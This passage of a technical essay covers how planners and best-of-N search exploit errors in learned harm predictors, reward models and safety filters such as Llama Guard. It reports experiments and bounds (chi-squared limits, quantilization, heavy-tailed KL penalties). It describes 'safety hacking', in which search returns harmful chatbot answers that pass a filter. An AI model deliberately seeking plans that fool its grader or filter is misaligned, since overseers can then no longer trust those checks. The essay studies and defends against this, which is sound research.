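The world models in the study predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state. The small network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it recovered this sum almost perfectly, but a network that tried to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average. For a plan a with H blocks, the mismatch is

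r(a) = (1/H) Σ_t ‖ g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t) ‖²

where g is the small network, ẑ_t and ẑ_{t+1} are consecutive predicted states, and s(a_t) is the sum of the planned actions in block t. The planner then minimizes ĉ(a) + λ r(a) instead of ĉ(a), with λ scaled so that the two terms have a comparable influence on the ranking. It prefers a good plan to a bad one if

λ [ r(bad) − r(good) ] > ĉ(good) − ĉ(bad)

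The check can work without reliably identifying bad plans, as long as it penalizes them more than good plans by enough to outweigh the model's error in favor of the bad ones.

With the check, CEM's adversarial rate on Wall fell to 10% and its success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.76, close to the 0.82 it reached with the corrected labels. Penalizing disagreement among five predictors instead gave a success rate of 0.61. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. All seven planners with high adversarial rates improved, five of them significantly. None of the other six improved significantly, and their success rates fell more often than they rose, so it makes sense to measure a planner's adversarial rate before adding the check.

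The small network is itself a learned model, and the planner now searches against it too. When the experimenters doubled the number of iterations, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall but changed little on Cube and TwoRoom. The longer search on Wall may have begun to find the check's errors as well, although the study didn't test this explanation.

### From missed goals to harm

The searches in these experiments minimize predicted distance to a goal, and a plan that misses its goal hasn't necessarily hurt anyone. But a search can exploit errors in predicted harm just as it exploits errors in predicted distance. Checking the plan's own forecast should be just as uninformative when that forecast is of a safe journey.

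The rates don't carry over to harm predictors, where they could be higher or lower. Usually only a few plans reach a given goal, so the planner has to search hard for a low-cost plan, but many plans may be almost harmless. If the delivery robot already has several routes with a predicted risk close to zero, it gains little by finding one whose risk is underestimated, unless that route is also faster. For harm predictors, conflict between safety and reward may therefore matter more than the length of the search.

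Harm is also worse because replanning can correct a wrong turn but can't undo hitting a pedestrian. Robots normally replan as they go, and in the experiments this recovered much of the lost success. On Wall, CEM reached a success rate of 0.88 with a second plan, almost as high as the 0.89 it reached with the check. (The released procedure also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse.) On Cube, the check still raised success from 0.70 to 0.81.

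The most relevant safety test found little sign of exploitation. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) trained world models on recorded data from two simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals without touching hazards. Each model included a harm predictor that estimated the distance to the nearest hazard. Younger then compared two sampling planners, CEM and MPPI, with a planner that refines a plan from a small MPPI search using the model's gradients, the directions in which small changes improve the score.

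The combined planner exploited the model about as much as the samplers did, even though it uses gradients, as most attacks on image classifiers do. Every planner's predicted return was about 2 units higher than its actual return. The combined planner's overestimate was within the samplers' range or within 0.02 of it, depending on how many steps ahead it planned. A gradient planner without a sampled starting plan had the largest overestimate at the two longer horizons. In the main comparison, it also ended 58% of its episodes in a violation, against 21% for the combined planner.

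This comparison is between the planners' returns. All of them search, so they could all be exploiting the model equally. Younger expected some optimism anyway, because the method's training biases the model's value estimates upward.

False acceptances by the harm predictor were rare, even though the two samplers compared 65,536 action sequences in each of six rounds at every step. With a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, a violation soon followed about 1 in 2,500 of the combined planner's plans that the predictor rated as safe, and about 1 in 30 of those it rated as unsafe. For each planner, 93% to 98% of violations followed a plan that the predictor had rated as unsafe. Most violations therefore happened when the planner had failed to find a plan that passed and carried out one that didn't.

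This predictor may have been unusually hard to exploit because it learned from direct measurements of distance, its training data contained many violations, and the robot had only two controls. The study could also have missed a modest effect, since it used 30 episodes per setting and one trained model for each. Still, the result is evidence that a learned harm predictor can withstand a heavy search, and the four-premise argument has to allow for that.

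### Whether an agent should search this way at all

The remedies so far improve the predictor or the score, but some AI alignment researchers think the design itself is at fault. They object to any agent that aims to find the plan a grader, such as a harm predictor, rates highest. Such an agent aims for a high rating rather than for safety, and a plan the grader wrongly rates highly serves that aim as well as a safe plan does. The agent is therefore in effect searching for ways past the grader. The designers then need a grader that is right about every plan the agent could think of, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

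In 2023, FAR.AI raised a related worry about methods that use a helper model to train or check a main AI system. A table in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the main system's ability to exploit the helper separately from its incentive to do so. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model gets a medium rating for ability, a high rating for incentive, and a high rating for overall risk. Imitation learning gets a low rating for incentive because the system only has to match recorded behaviour. Auditing tools get a low rating for ability and a medium rating for incentive, since the main system doesn't learn from the audit.

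These ratings are subjective, but the distinction is useful for harm predictors. A predictor inside the planner's score is in the same position as the reward model. A predictor applied only to the finished plan is closer to an audit, unless the planner keeps trying new plans until one passes. FAR.AI also noted that the "adversary" might be as simple as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training.

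The critics of grader-seeking agents accept planning and evaluating plans. A person who wants a safe trip may compare three routes and take the one that seems safest. They might choose wrongly, but they don't want a route that merely seems safe, and they would be glad to learn of a mistake. The critics think a capable AI system could work in a similar way. If it could reflect on its own methods, it would consider the consequences of how it chooses plans as well as the consequences of each plan. It would foresee that an exhaustive search for the highest-rated plan tends to return one that exploits errors in its own evaluations, so it would avoid that kind of search for the sake of its own goals.

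Other researchers have replied that this moves the problem elsewhere, because someone still has to give the system its concern for safety. If training instils a slightly wrong version, a capable agent will select its plans just as strongly for the wrong thing. Comparing only a few plans is not safe either, because selection can happen before the comparison. A trained policy may consider a single action, but thousands of training updates have already selected that action for its low predicted harm.

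People compare only a few plans at a time, yet they still fall for frauds and join cults, sometimes after reasoning their way into it. An AI system that has to find better plans than people do may also need to search more widely. The critics answer that making such mistakes is different from seeking them out, and that the difference matters more as the search gets stronger. Both sides seem to agree that exhaustive search against a flawed grader is dangerous, but they disagree about whether any alternative is both as capable and easier to get right.

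No experiment has settled this, but engineers using CEM or MPPI can measure how a planner's results change as it searches, and choose the method with the better results. On Wall, stopping CEM early raised its success rate from 0.39 to 0.56, while the full search with the round-trip check reached 0.76. In that case, repairing the score worked better than searching less.

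## How much search a predictor can bear

To decide when to stop a search, engineers need to measure how far it has gone. They can do this by comparing the distribution of plans the search chooses with the proposal distribution it started from. Counting plans isn't enough, because CEM moves further than best-of-N with the same number of plans.

### Measuring search strength

Let p be the distribution of the chosen plan and q the proposal distribution. The density ratio of a plan is

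w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

which is the factor by which the search makes that plan more likely. If a planner draws 256 plans and picks one of the best 16 at random, those 16 each have a ratio of 16 and the other 240 have a ratio of zero. Without any search, every ratio is 1.

The simplest summary of a search is its largest density ratio. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio over the chosen plans, and the χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the squared distance between the ratio and 1 over the proposals:

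KL(p‖q) = E_{x∼p}[log w(x)]

χ²(p‖q) = E_{x∼q}[(w(x) − 1)²]

For a planner that picks at random from the best k of N plans, the largest ratio of a plan's probability with search to its probability without search is N/k, the KL divergence is log(N/k) and the χ² divergence is N/k − 1. Both divergences are zero without search. All three measures depend only on N/k, so it makes little difference which one engineers use.

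The choice of measure makes a large difference when the search very strongly favours a few plans. Suppose the delivery robot takes an ordinary route 99% of the time, but 1% of the time it takes a route from a group that makes up one in a million proposals. The KL divergence is only 0.08, compared with 0.69 for picking at random from the better half of the plans, so by that measure the robot hardly searches. But √χ² is 10, compared with 1 for the better half, and the largest probability ratio is 10,000.

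### The largest gap a search can open

Bakshi and Bose use the χ² divergence to limit how far a search can mislead a planner. Their model predicts reward, but the argument works for harm if one reverses the sign, so that a gain is a reduction in harm. Let u(x) = c(x) − ĉ(x) be the amount by which the predictor underrates plan x. The predicted gain from the search is E_q[ĉ] − E_p[ĉ], and the true gain is E_q[c] − E_p[c]. Subtracting one from the other leaves

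predicted gain − true gain = E_p[u] − E_q[u] = E_q[(w − 1)(u − ū)]

where ū is the average of u over the proposals. (Including ū changes nothing, because w − 1 averages zero.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares, so

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ √χ²(p‖q)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predictor's error over the proposals. An error that all plans share doesn't count towards σ.

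For the best k of 256 plans, √χ² is √(256/k − 1). The last column shows the largest possible gap if σ is 0.02:

| Plans kept (k) | Largest density ratio | KL | √χ² | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 16 | 2.77 | 3.9 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 64 | 4.16 | 7.9 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 256 | 5.55 | 16.0 | 0.32 |

These are worst cases, but a blind spot can produce them. Suppose the robot compares 256 routes, and the predictor underrates the risk of the loading yard by 0.19 but is exactly right about every other route. Then σ is about 0.012. If the robot picks the yard, the bound is 16 × 0.012, or about 0.19, which equals the actual error. Independent normal errors with the same σ would produce an average gap of only about 0.03, even if all the routes were equally risky. The bound is therefore much too high for independent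 random errors, but exact when the search picks the only route the predictor got wrong.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had earlier used a similar bound for language models, with the mean squared error in place of σ². They also proved that best-of-N can do as badly as such a bound suggests, because in the worst case the loss from an imperfect reward model grows roughly with the square root of N. They proposed an alternative that limits the χ² divergence separately from the number of samples, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

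### When to stop searching

If engineers know σ, they can subtract the largest possible gap from the predicted gain. What remains is a guaranteed gain:

guaranteed gain = predicted gain − σ √χ²

Without search, the guaranteed gain is zero, so the planner should search only if it can guarantee more than that. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows when it can't. If σ̂ and σ are the standard deviations of the predictions and the errors over the proposals, the predicted gain is at most σ̂ √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most (σ̂ − σ) √χ². If the errors vary at least as much as the predictions, no search can guarantee a gain. In the earlier example of a predictor that rated harmful routes as safer, the standard deviation was 0.018 for the predictions and 0.03 for the errors, so this rule would have correctly ruled out search.

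When σ is smaller than σ̂, Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from the weights

w(x) = max(0, (t − ĉ(x)) / τ)

Plans with a predicted harm above the cutoff t get no weight, and the others get more weight the further they fall below it. The planner sets t so that the weights average 1. The best temperature τ satisfies

τ √χ² = σ

The planner can calculate the left-hand side from its own weights. This product equals σ̂ at high temperatures and falls as the temperature drops, so the planner can lower the temperature until the product reaches σ.

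Ordinary MPPI has no such stopping point. At very low temperatures it picks the best-scoring plan, and its guarantee gets worse as it draws more samples. With N normally distributed scores, the best score's lead over the average grows roughly with √(2 log N), while the allowance for error grows with √(N − 1). In the earlier building-site example, σ is about 0.016. The best-scoring of 10,000 routes has a predicted risk 0.067 below the average, but the allowance for error is 0.016 × 100, or 1.6, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

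### Robots that search against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose tested how much search their reward models could bear on simulated robots. HalfCheetah had to run forwards, Hopper had to hop forwards, and a robot arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. Labellers chose the better clip from each pair of short clips, and the experimenters trained a reward model on these choices. Crowd workers had labelled the HalfCheetah and Hopper clips. For the arm, a simulated labeller with some random error labelled most of the pairs, and the two authors labelled some themselves, with the clips in random order.

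The experimenters also trained a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At every step, an MPPI planner made 256 random variations of the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps and weighted them by predicted reward. The table gives the average true return. "Hard search" means a temperature of 0.01 and "gentle search" a temperature of 3. In the last column, the planner used the true reward.

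| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

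Harder search lowered the true return in every row. The worst result came from the human labels. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but hard search opened it in none of 20, and its return was 76% lower. The last column shows that search with the true reward beat the cloned policy on every task in the table except Hopper, so the search itself was usually not at fault. On Hopper, hard search often made the robot fall over after the 20 steps that the plan covered.

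The human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the person could decide, but the person could not decide 55 of the 300 pairs. When the experimenters put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they left out the 55 undecided pairs, still using the true order for the rest. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead still gave 6 of 10, so the planner seems to have needed the close comparisons in particular. People who label harm may have the same difficulty with near misses, which can look much like safe passes.

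On the window task, hard search raised the return from 295, which the robot got by averaging the random variations, to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels. More labels made search safe on the drawer task, where hard search reached 948 with 2,000 simulated labels. On the plate task, however, hard search did even worse with 2,000 labels than with 500, reaching only 319.

Within each task, the true return roughly followed a curve in √KL that rose or fell at first and then bent downwards. It peaked at a √KL of about 1.2 for HalfCheetah and 1.0 for Hopper, which is about as much search as picking at random from the best 24% and 37% of the plans, respectively. On the drawer task with 500 labels and on the plate task, any search lowered the true return.

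Best-of-N also did badly with few labels. In a separate test, the robot chose among noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action. With 500 labels, choosing the best of 16 on the drawer task gave a return of 530, compared with 755 for a single noisy action. With 2,000 labels, choosing the best of N beat a single noisy action at every N.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The reward model trained on 500 drawer labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores on the planner's own 256 proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. If scores and returns are normally distributed, a model with that correlation orders about 52% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. For the Hopper model, the correlation was higher on the proposals (0.66) than on the labelled data (0.08).

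This is probably because the two tests involve different comparisons. The arm's labelled clips came from episodes with random noise ranging from none to a great deal, so many pairs were easy to order. The planner's proposals are all variations of one plan from one position. Similarly, a harm predictor might reliably distinguish a pavement from a motorway, but the delivery robot needs it to rank 256 slightly different paths past a parked bicycle.

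Bakshi and Bose therefore suggest measuring the error on the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks 100 pairs of these plans, and the engineers count the share C that the model orders the same way. They convert C into an estimated correlation and then into an error spread:

ρ̂ = sin(π(C − ½)), σ = σ̂ √(1 − ρ̂²)

If ρ̂ is zero or negative, the planner doesn't search. Otherwise it lowers the temperature until τ √χ² equals σ.

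When the true return supplied the rankings, this rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86 to 94% of the cloned policy's return. Hard search with the same five reward models succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on the drawer and 6 of 10 on the plate. With the models trained on human labels, the rule never searched. The rule mostly helped by avoiding damage, since the cloned policy alone still did better on both the drawer and the plate. It beat the cloned policy on Hopper but gave up some of the possible gain on the window task.

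The rule is less reliable when people do the ranking. When the author who had labelled the training clips also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner trusted the model too much and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened the drawer every time. A person who shares the model's mistakes can't reveal them, so a harm predictor needs a check by someone who didn't label its training data. Disagreement among several models has a similar weakness. The five reward models had learned from the same labels, and their disagreement understated the error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. (New labels on the planner's own trajectories helped most.)

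With the true value of σ, the rule didn't lower the expected return at any of the 2,042 states the experimenters checked. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. For harm, the worst state may matter more than the average, because a robot that makes thousands of choices will eventually reach it.

Rare errors make σ hard to estimate. If the loading yard is the only misjudged route among 256 and engineers check 100 routes, they have a 61% chance of missing it. They would then conclude that σ is zero and put no limit on the robot's search. The guarantee also covers only the choice among the proposals at each step, not harm from the random variations themselves or consequences beyond the end of the plan.

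### Picking at random from the top plans

Quantilization limits harm without any estimate of the predictor's errors. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 paper as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the proposals by score and picks one at random from the top fraction f, weighted by how likely each proposal was to begin with. No plan becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before, so if harm is never negative,

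E_p[c] = E_q[w c] ≤ E_q[c] / f

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives two examples. A plan drawn at random from the top 10% of proposals has at most 10 times the expected harm of a random proposal, and one drawn from the top 1% has at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the predictor is wrong about every plan, because the proof doesn't use its scores. Taylor also showed that quantilization is the best strategy among those with the same limit on harm.

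Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the robot's proposed routes ends in a collision, and the predictor rates all of these routes perfectly safe. The robot might collide every time if it always takes the top-scoring route. If it picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of routes, it collides at most 1% of the time.

The example also shows that, for rare harms, a limit on the largest density ratio is much safer than a limit on χ² or KL divergence. Picking from the top 10% gives a largest density ratio of 10, a χ² divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3. If engineers impose only one of these values as a limit, the worst possible collision rate is 1% for the ratio, 9.6% for χ² and 43% for KL.

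The guarantee depends on the proposal distribution rather than the predictor, which can be a serious weakness because the proposals have to be very safe on average. In the building-site example, a random route has a risk of 0.087, and ten times that is 0.87. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems and adds that the unmodelled part of the reward must have an upper limit. Otherwise, large hidden benefits in some proposals could offset large hidden harms in others, and the average would look harmless. The guarantee also doesn't cover a planner that picks something outside the proposal distribution.

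Repeated choices weaken the guarantee quickly. If the robot picks from the top 10% ten times in a row, a particular sequence of choices can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the proposal distribution. A planner that replans 40 times a second makes ten choices in a quarter of a second. One remedy is to quantilize over whole journeys instead of single steps, but that requires a proposal distribution over journeys that is safe enough.

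Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores, using people's recorded play as the proposals. In all three games, the quantilizers earned more true reward than a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the misleading score. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in a version of Hopper, when sampling from the top 1% of proposals. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the pinball game, the only one that met the theorem's conditions.

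In practice, the proposal distribution is often a model that has learned to imitate people, and it may propose things that they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this is hard to avoid. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out every action that its teacher would reject, so it has to give some of them a small probability, which a search can then amplify. If an imitator gives a dangerous shortcut a probability of 1 in 1,000, a robot that picks from the highest-scoring 1% of the imitator's proposals might take the shortcut 10% of the time, even though no human driver would. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they had no practical version to test.

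### Heavy tails and limits on KL

Developers of language models usually limit the search by subtracting a penalty from the reward during training, proportional to the new model's KL divergence from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the scores have heavy tails. For any such distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

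The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a very high score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to m/t, leaving the other plans in their old proportions. The average score rises by about m or more, because a share m/t of the plans now scores at least t. The KL divergence is roughly

KL ≈ (m/t) log[ (m/t) / P(score > t) ]

Suppose m is 10 and t is 10,000, so one plan in 1,000 scores above 10,000. If the original probability of exceeding t was 1/t³, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is about 0.02. If it was e^(−t), an exponential tail, the divergence is about 10. As t rises further, the heavy-tailed divergence approaches zero, while the average score stays at least as high.

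If the high scores come from errors, this policy is no better than the original. It behaves normally 999 times out of 1,000, and otherwise carries out a plan whose score is far too high. For a planner that minimizes learned costs, these would be the plans whose costs the model underestimates the most. If c is the probability of a collision, the rare plans add at most 0.001 to it. For any harm measured between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the expected harm can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a tight KL limit still gives some protection. If the harm has no upper limit, as with money lost or people injured, a small KL divergence does not limit how much the expected harm can rise.

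Light tails are less of a concern. Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL then also limits the average score, and that if the errors are also independent of the true result, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving that result. To look for exploitable texts, they searched for token sequences with high rewards in one open reward model. The highest-reward sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Developers can also cap the scores to remove heavy tails, but a cap on a harm score would make the planner treat a large harm and a much larger one as equally bad.

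In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. They prove that limiting the divergence at any order above 1 also limits how far the average score can rise, even with the moderately heavy tails they study. They trained a language model on rewards raised to a high power to make the tails heavy, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed, but with a penalty of order 2 or higher it rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern when they trained a model to exploit an unmodified reward model with nonsense text.

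Part of this improvement may come from searching less. The Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so at a fixed penalty weight, a higher order restrains the model more. Bakshi and Bose compared their χ² weights with ordinary MPPI weights at the same KL divergence and found similar true returns. On their robots, the χ² weights helped mainly by staying closer to the proposals.

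## Seeking reward among plans that pass a harm filter

The simulated robots in the previous section optimized the learned score that contained the errors. A planner with a hard limit on predicted harm uses its harm predictor only to discard plans, so it gains nothing by reducing predicted harm further below the limit. But it can still select the predictor's errors if the harmful plans that pass the filter also have the highest reward.

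### A good filter and a fast shortcut

Suppose the delivery robot compares 1,000 routes, of which 50 are dangerous. The filter accepts every safe route and rejects each dangerous one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. On average, one dangerous route gets through along with the 950 safe ones, so a route picked at random from those accepted has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous.

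Now suppose the dangerous routes are also the fastest, perhaps because they cut through loading yards and building sites. A robot that wants the fastest accepted route will take a dangerous one whenever at least one gets through. The probability of that is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The search has made a dangerous route about 600 times as likely, although the robot never ranked the routes by harm. To reduce that probability to 1%, engineers would need a filter that catches each dangerous route with probability 0.9998.

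The result depends on how speed and danger are related. If the dangerous routes were no faster than the others, the robot would take one about once in a thousand times, and if they were the slowest, it would almost never take one. The result also depends on the errors being independent. If all 50 routes pass the same chain, and the filter either recognizes the chain or doesn't, then the probability is only 2%. But that is the probability of getting a filter that misses the chain, and a robot with that filter would drive into the chain on every trip.

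### Industrial designs that pass a learned constraint

Engineers who optimize industrial designs sometimes replace a slow simulation with a learned constraint. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) warns that optimization can systematically exploit small errors in such a constraint. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026), Thind, Liang and colleagues measured how often this happens in three simulated systems: a reactor that must produce enough benzene, a chemical plant that must maintain a minimum product flow, and a water network that must maintain pressure at every junction. The optimizer optimized a separate objective and used the learned constraint only as a limit.

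Adding a safety margin barely reduced the share of returned designs that broke the true constraint. The experimenters set the margin to cover the constraint model's error on about 90% of random designs, and it did so on 89 to 94%. But the share of returned designs that broke the constraint fell only from 48.8% to 48.5% for the reactor, from 36.6% to 35.2% for the plant and from 50.7% to 48.5% for the water network.

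In a further test on the reactor and the plant, the margin covered as few as 17% of the returned designs. To check whether the model was simply poor near the limit, where optimizers tend to end up, Thind and colleagues looked at random designs that were just as close to it. In almost every run, the margin covered a larger share of these than of the returned designs, by 12 to 70 percentage points. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimizer away from the limit, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs. The optimizer's choice of designs was therefore the main cause of the low coverage.

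They also prove that a margin can have exactly the intended coverage on random designs while any share of the designs the optimizer returns, from none to all, breaks the constraint. Their remedy is to test those returned designs. They ran the optimizer on 300 new objectives, checked each result in the simulator, and approved a margin if at most 19 designs failed. When they rechecked 22 approved margins on fresh objectives, the highest failure rate was 5%, against a target of at most 12%. Choosing and approving one margin took 1,800 simulator runs, and the approval no longer holds if the optimizer or the mix of objectives changes.

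### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues give a theory of this failure for best-of-N sampling with a hard limit. They define safety hacking as returning a plan that passes the filter but is actually harmful, so returning no plan doesn't count.

The theory separates two causes of dangerous choices. Contamination is the presence of false acceptances among the plans that pass the filter. Amplification is how much maximizing reward further raises the probability of returning one. In the route example, contamination is about 0.1%, and amplification raises the probability of a dangerous choice to 64%.

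The amount of amplification depends on the highest rewards in each group. Let T_safe(t) be the probability that a single proposal is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above t. Let T_harm(t) be the corresponding probability for a false acceptance. If at least one false acceptance scores above t and no safe accepted plan does, the planner has to return a harmful plan. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

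(1 − T_safe)^N − (1 − T_safe − T_harm)^N

If instead some safe accepted plan scores above t and no false acceptance does, the planner can't return a harmful plan. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at most

1 − (1 − T_harm)^N + (1 − T_safe − T_harm)^N

Both bounds hold for every t, so we can choose t separately to make each as tight as possible. For example, suppose 1% of proposals are false acceptances with a higher learned reward than any safe plan. Setting t to the best safe plan's learned reward makes T_safe zero, and the lower bound is then 63% for 100 proposals and 99% for 500.

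N × T_safe(t) is the expected number of safe accepted plans above t, and N × T_harm(t) is the expected number of false acceptances above it. By the same reasoning, if t can rise with N so that the first number falls to zero while the second grows without limit, the probability of safety hacking tends to 1. This happens, for instance, if true rewards stay within a finite range and the reward model's errors are normal in both groups but more spread out for false acceptances. Making false acceptances rarer then raises the N at which safety hacking becomes likely, but the probability still tends to 1.

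High average accuracy doesn't prevent it either. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with just two possible plans, one safe and one harmful. The harmful plan makes up a share ε of the proposals, barely passes the filter and has a slightly higher learned reward. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the reward model are both proportional to √ε, so they can be as small as one likes. But the planner returns the harmful plan whenever it appears among the N proposals, which has probability

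1 − (1 − ε)^N

With about 1/ε proposals, the chance of a harmful choice is 63%, and with 3/ε it is 95%. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the limit on predicted harm is 0.05, the filter's root-mean-square error is only 0.0095, yet 30,000 proposals lead to a harmful choice 95% of the time. That number of proposals is realistic for a robot, since the sampling planners in Younger's experiments compared more than twice as many action sequences in every round. The case is artificial, so we can't use it to estimate how common such failures are, but it rules out any guarantee based on average error alone.

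### A simulation with known errors

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation with three kinds of plan. Of the proposed plans, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and 60% failed. The true reward was 0.8 for the safe plans and 0.2 for the harmful ones that passed. The learned reward was the true reward plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe plans and 1.0 for the harmful ones.

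With one proposal, 2.3% of the returned plans were harmful, close to the 2.5% rate among accepted plans. With 8,192 proposals, 99.96% were harmful, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20.

Drawing more plans did not cause this by itself. When the planner picked at random from the accepted plans, the rate stayed near 2.5% however many it drew. When safe and harmful plans both had an error of 0.2, choosing the highest reward brought the rate down to zero by N = 32, because the safe plans were truly better and the errors no longer hid it. With an error of 0.6 for the harmful plans, the rate was 70% at N = 8,192.

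### Chatbot answers to harmful requests

The language-model experiment used 714 test prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. A small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated 256 answers to each. The filter, Meta's safety model Llama Guard 3, passed an answer if it predicted at most a 5% probability that the answer was unsafe. The Beaver reward model then ranked the answers that passed. Wachi and colleagues judged true harm with a separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections.

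Among the requests for which some answer passed, the planner returned a harmful answer 9.1% of the time at N = 1 and 13.4% at N = 256. The experimenters then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept the answers, filter decisions and harm labels the same. This time the rate fell to 6.8%.

A harmful answer can win because no safe answer passed the filter, or because it had a higher learned reward than every safe answer that passed. The last two columns of the table show how much of the rate at N = 256 comes from each cause. The third row comes from a further test with ShieldGemma, a Google filter.

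| Filter and reward model | Harmful at N = 1 | Harmful at N = 256 | No safe answer passed | Harmful answer outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With one answer, the reward model has nothing to rank, so every harmful result comes from the first cause. With 256 answers, a safe one nearly always passes the filter. This lowers the rate of harmful results by 7.5 percentage points with Llama Guard, so search makes the planner more harmful only if harmful answers outscore the safe ones more than 7.5% of the time. This happened with the Beaver reward model but not with the Skywork one.

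The rise with ShieldGemma is less certain because the two rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. However, these rates exclude requests for which no answer passed the filter, and the share of such requests fell from 14.2% to 1.3% as N grew. The share of all requests that received a harmful answer therefore rose from about 10% to about 15%.

The harm labels are imperfect. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that the HarmBench classifier matched human judgements on 82.5% of a labelled test set. Some of the apparent safety hacking may therefore be harmless answers that the classifier mislabelled, and a search could favour those too. The main result does have some support from a second judge, GPT-5-mini, which scored answers for being both safe and useful. With Beaver, these scores got worse as N grew, even though the learned reward kept rising.

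### Why the reward model changed the result

The two reward models learned from different kinds of comparison. Beaver comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), in which annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The more complete answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Beaver learned only from the helpfulness rankings, so it probably favours a detailed harmful answer over a refusal.

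Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) trained their models on 26 million comparisons from many sources and included safety among their tests. Skywork may therefore give higher rewards to refusals. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the scores they observed. Among the answers that passed the filter, the highest rewards went to harmful answers with Beaver and to safe answers with Skywork.

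Dai and colleagues had a good reason to separate the rankings, since annotators then don't have to weigh helpfulness against harm. They also trained a cost model to account for harm. But if developers combine a helpfulness-only reward model with a hard filter, harmful answers that pass the filter aren't ranked any lower for being harmful.

The reversal shows that more search can increase or reduce harm. It amplifies the filter's errors when the highest-scoring harmful plans that pass the filter tend to outscore the best safe plans, and it reduces harm when the safe plans score higher often enough. For example, more search would make a delivery robot more likely to take a dangerous route if its dangerous routes were shortcuts, but not if they were detours.

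A rate that falls up to N = 256 could still rise later. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same competition between correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and coding problems. If the rewards in both groups are normally distributed, the averages matter most at small N and the standard deviations at large N. Suppose the correct answers have the higher average, μ_c > μ_w, but the incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation, σ_w > σ_c. Accuracy then rises at first and later falls. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

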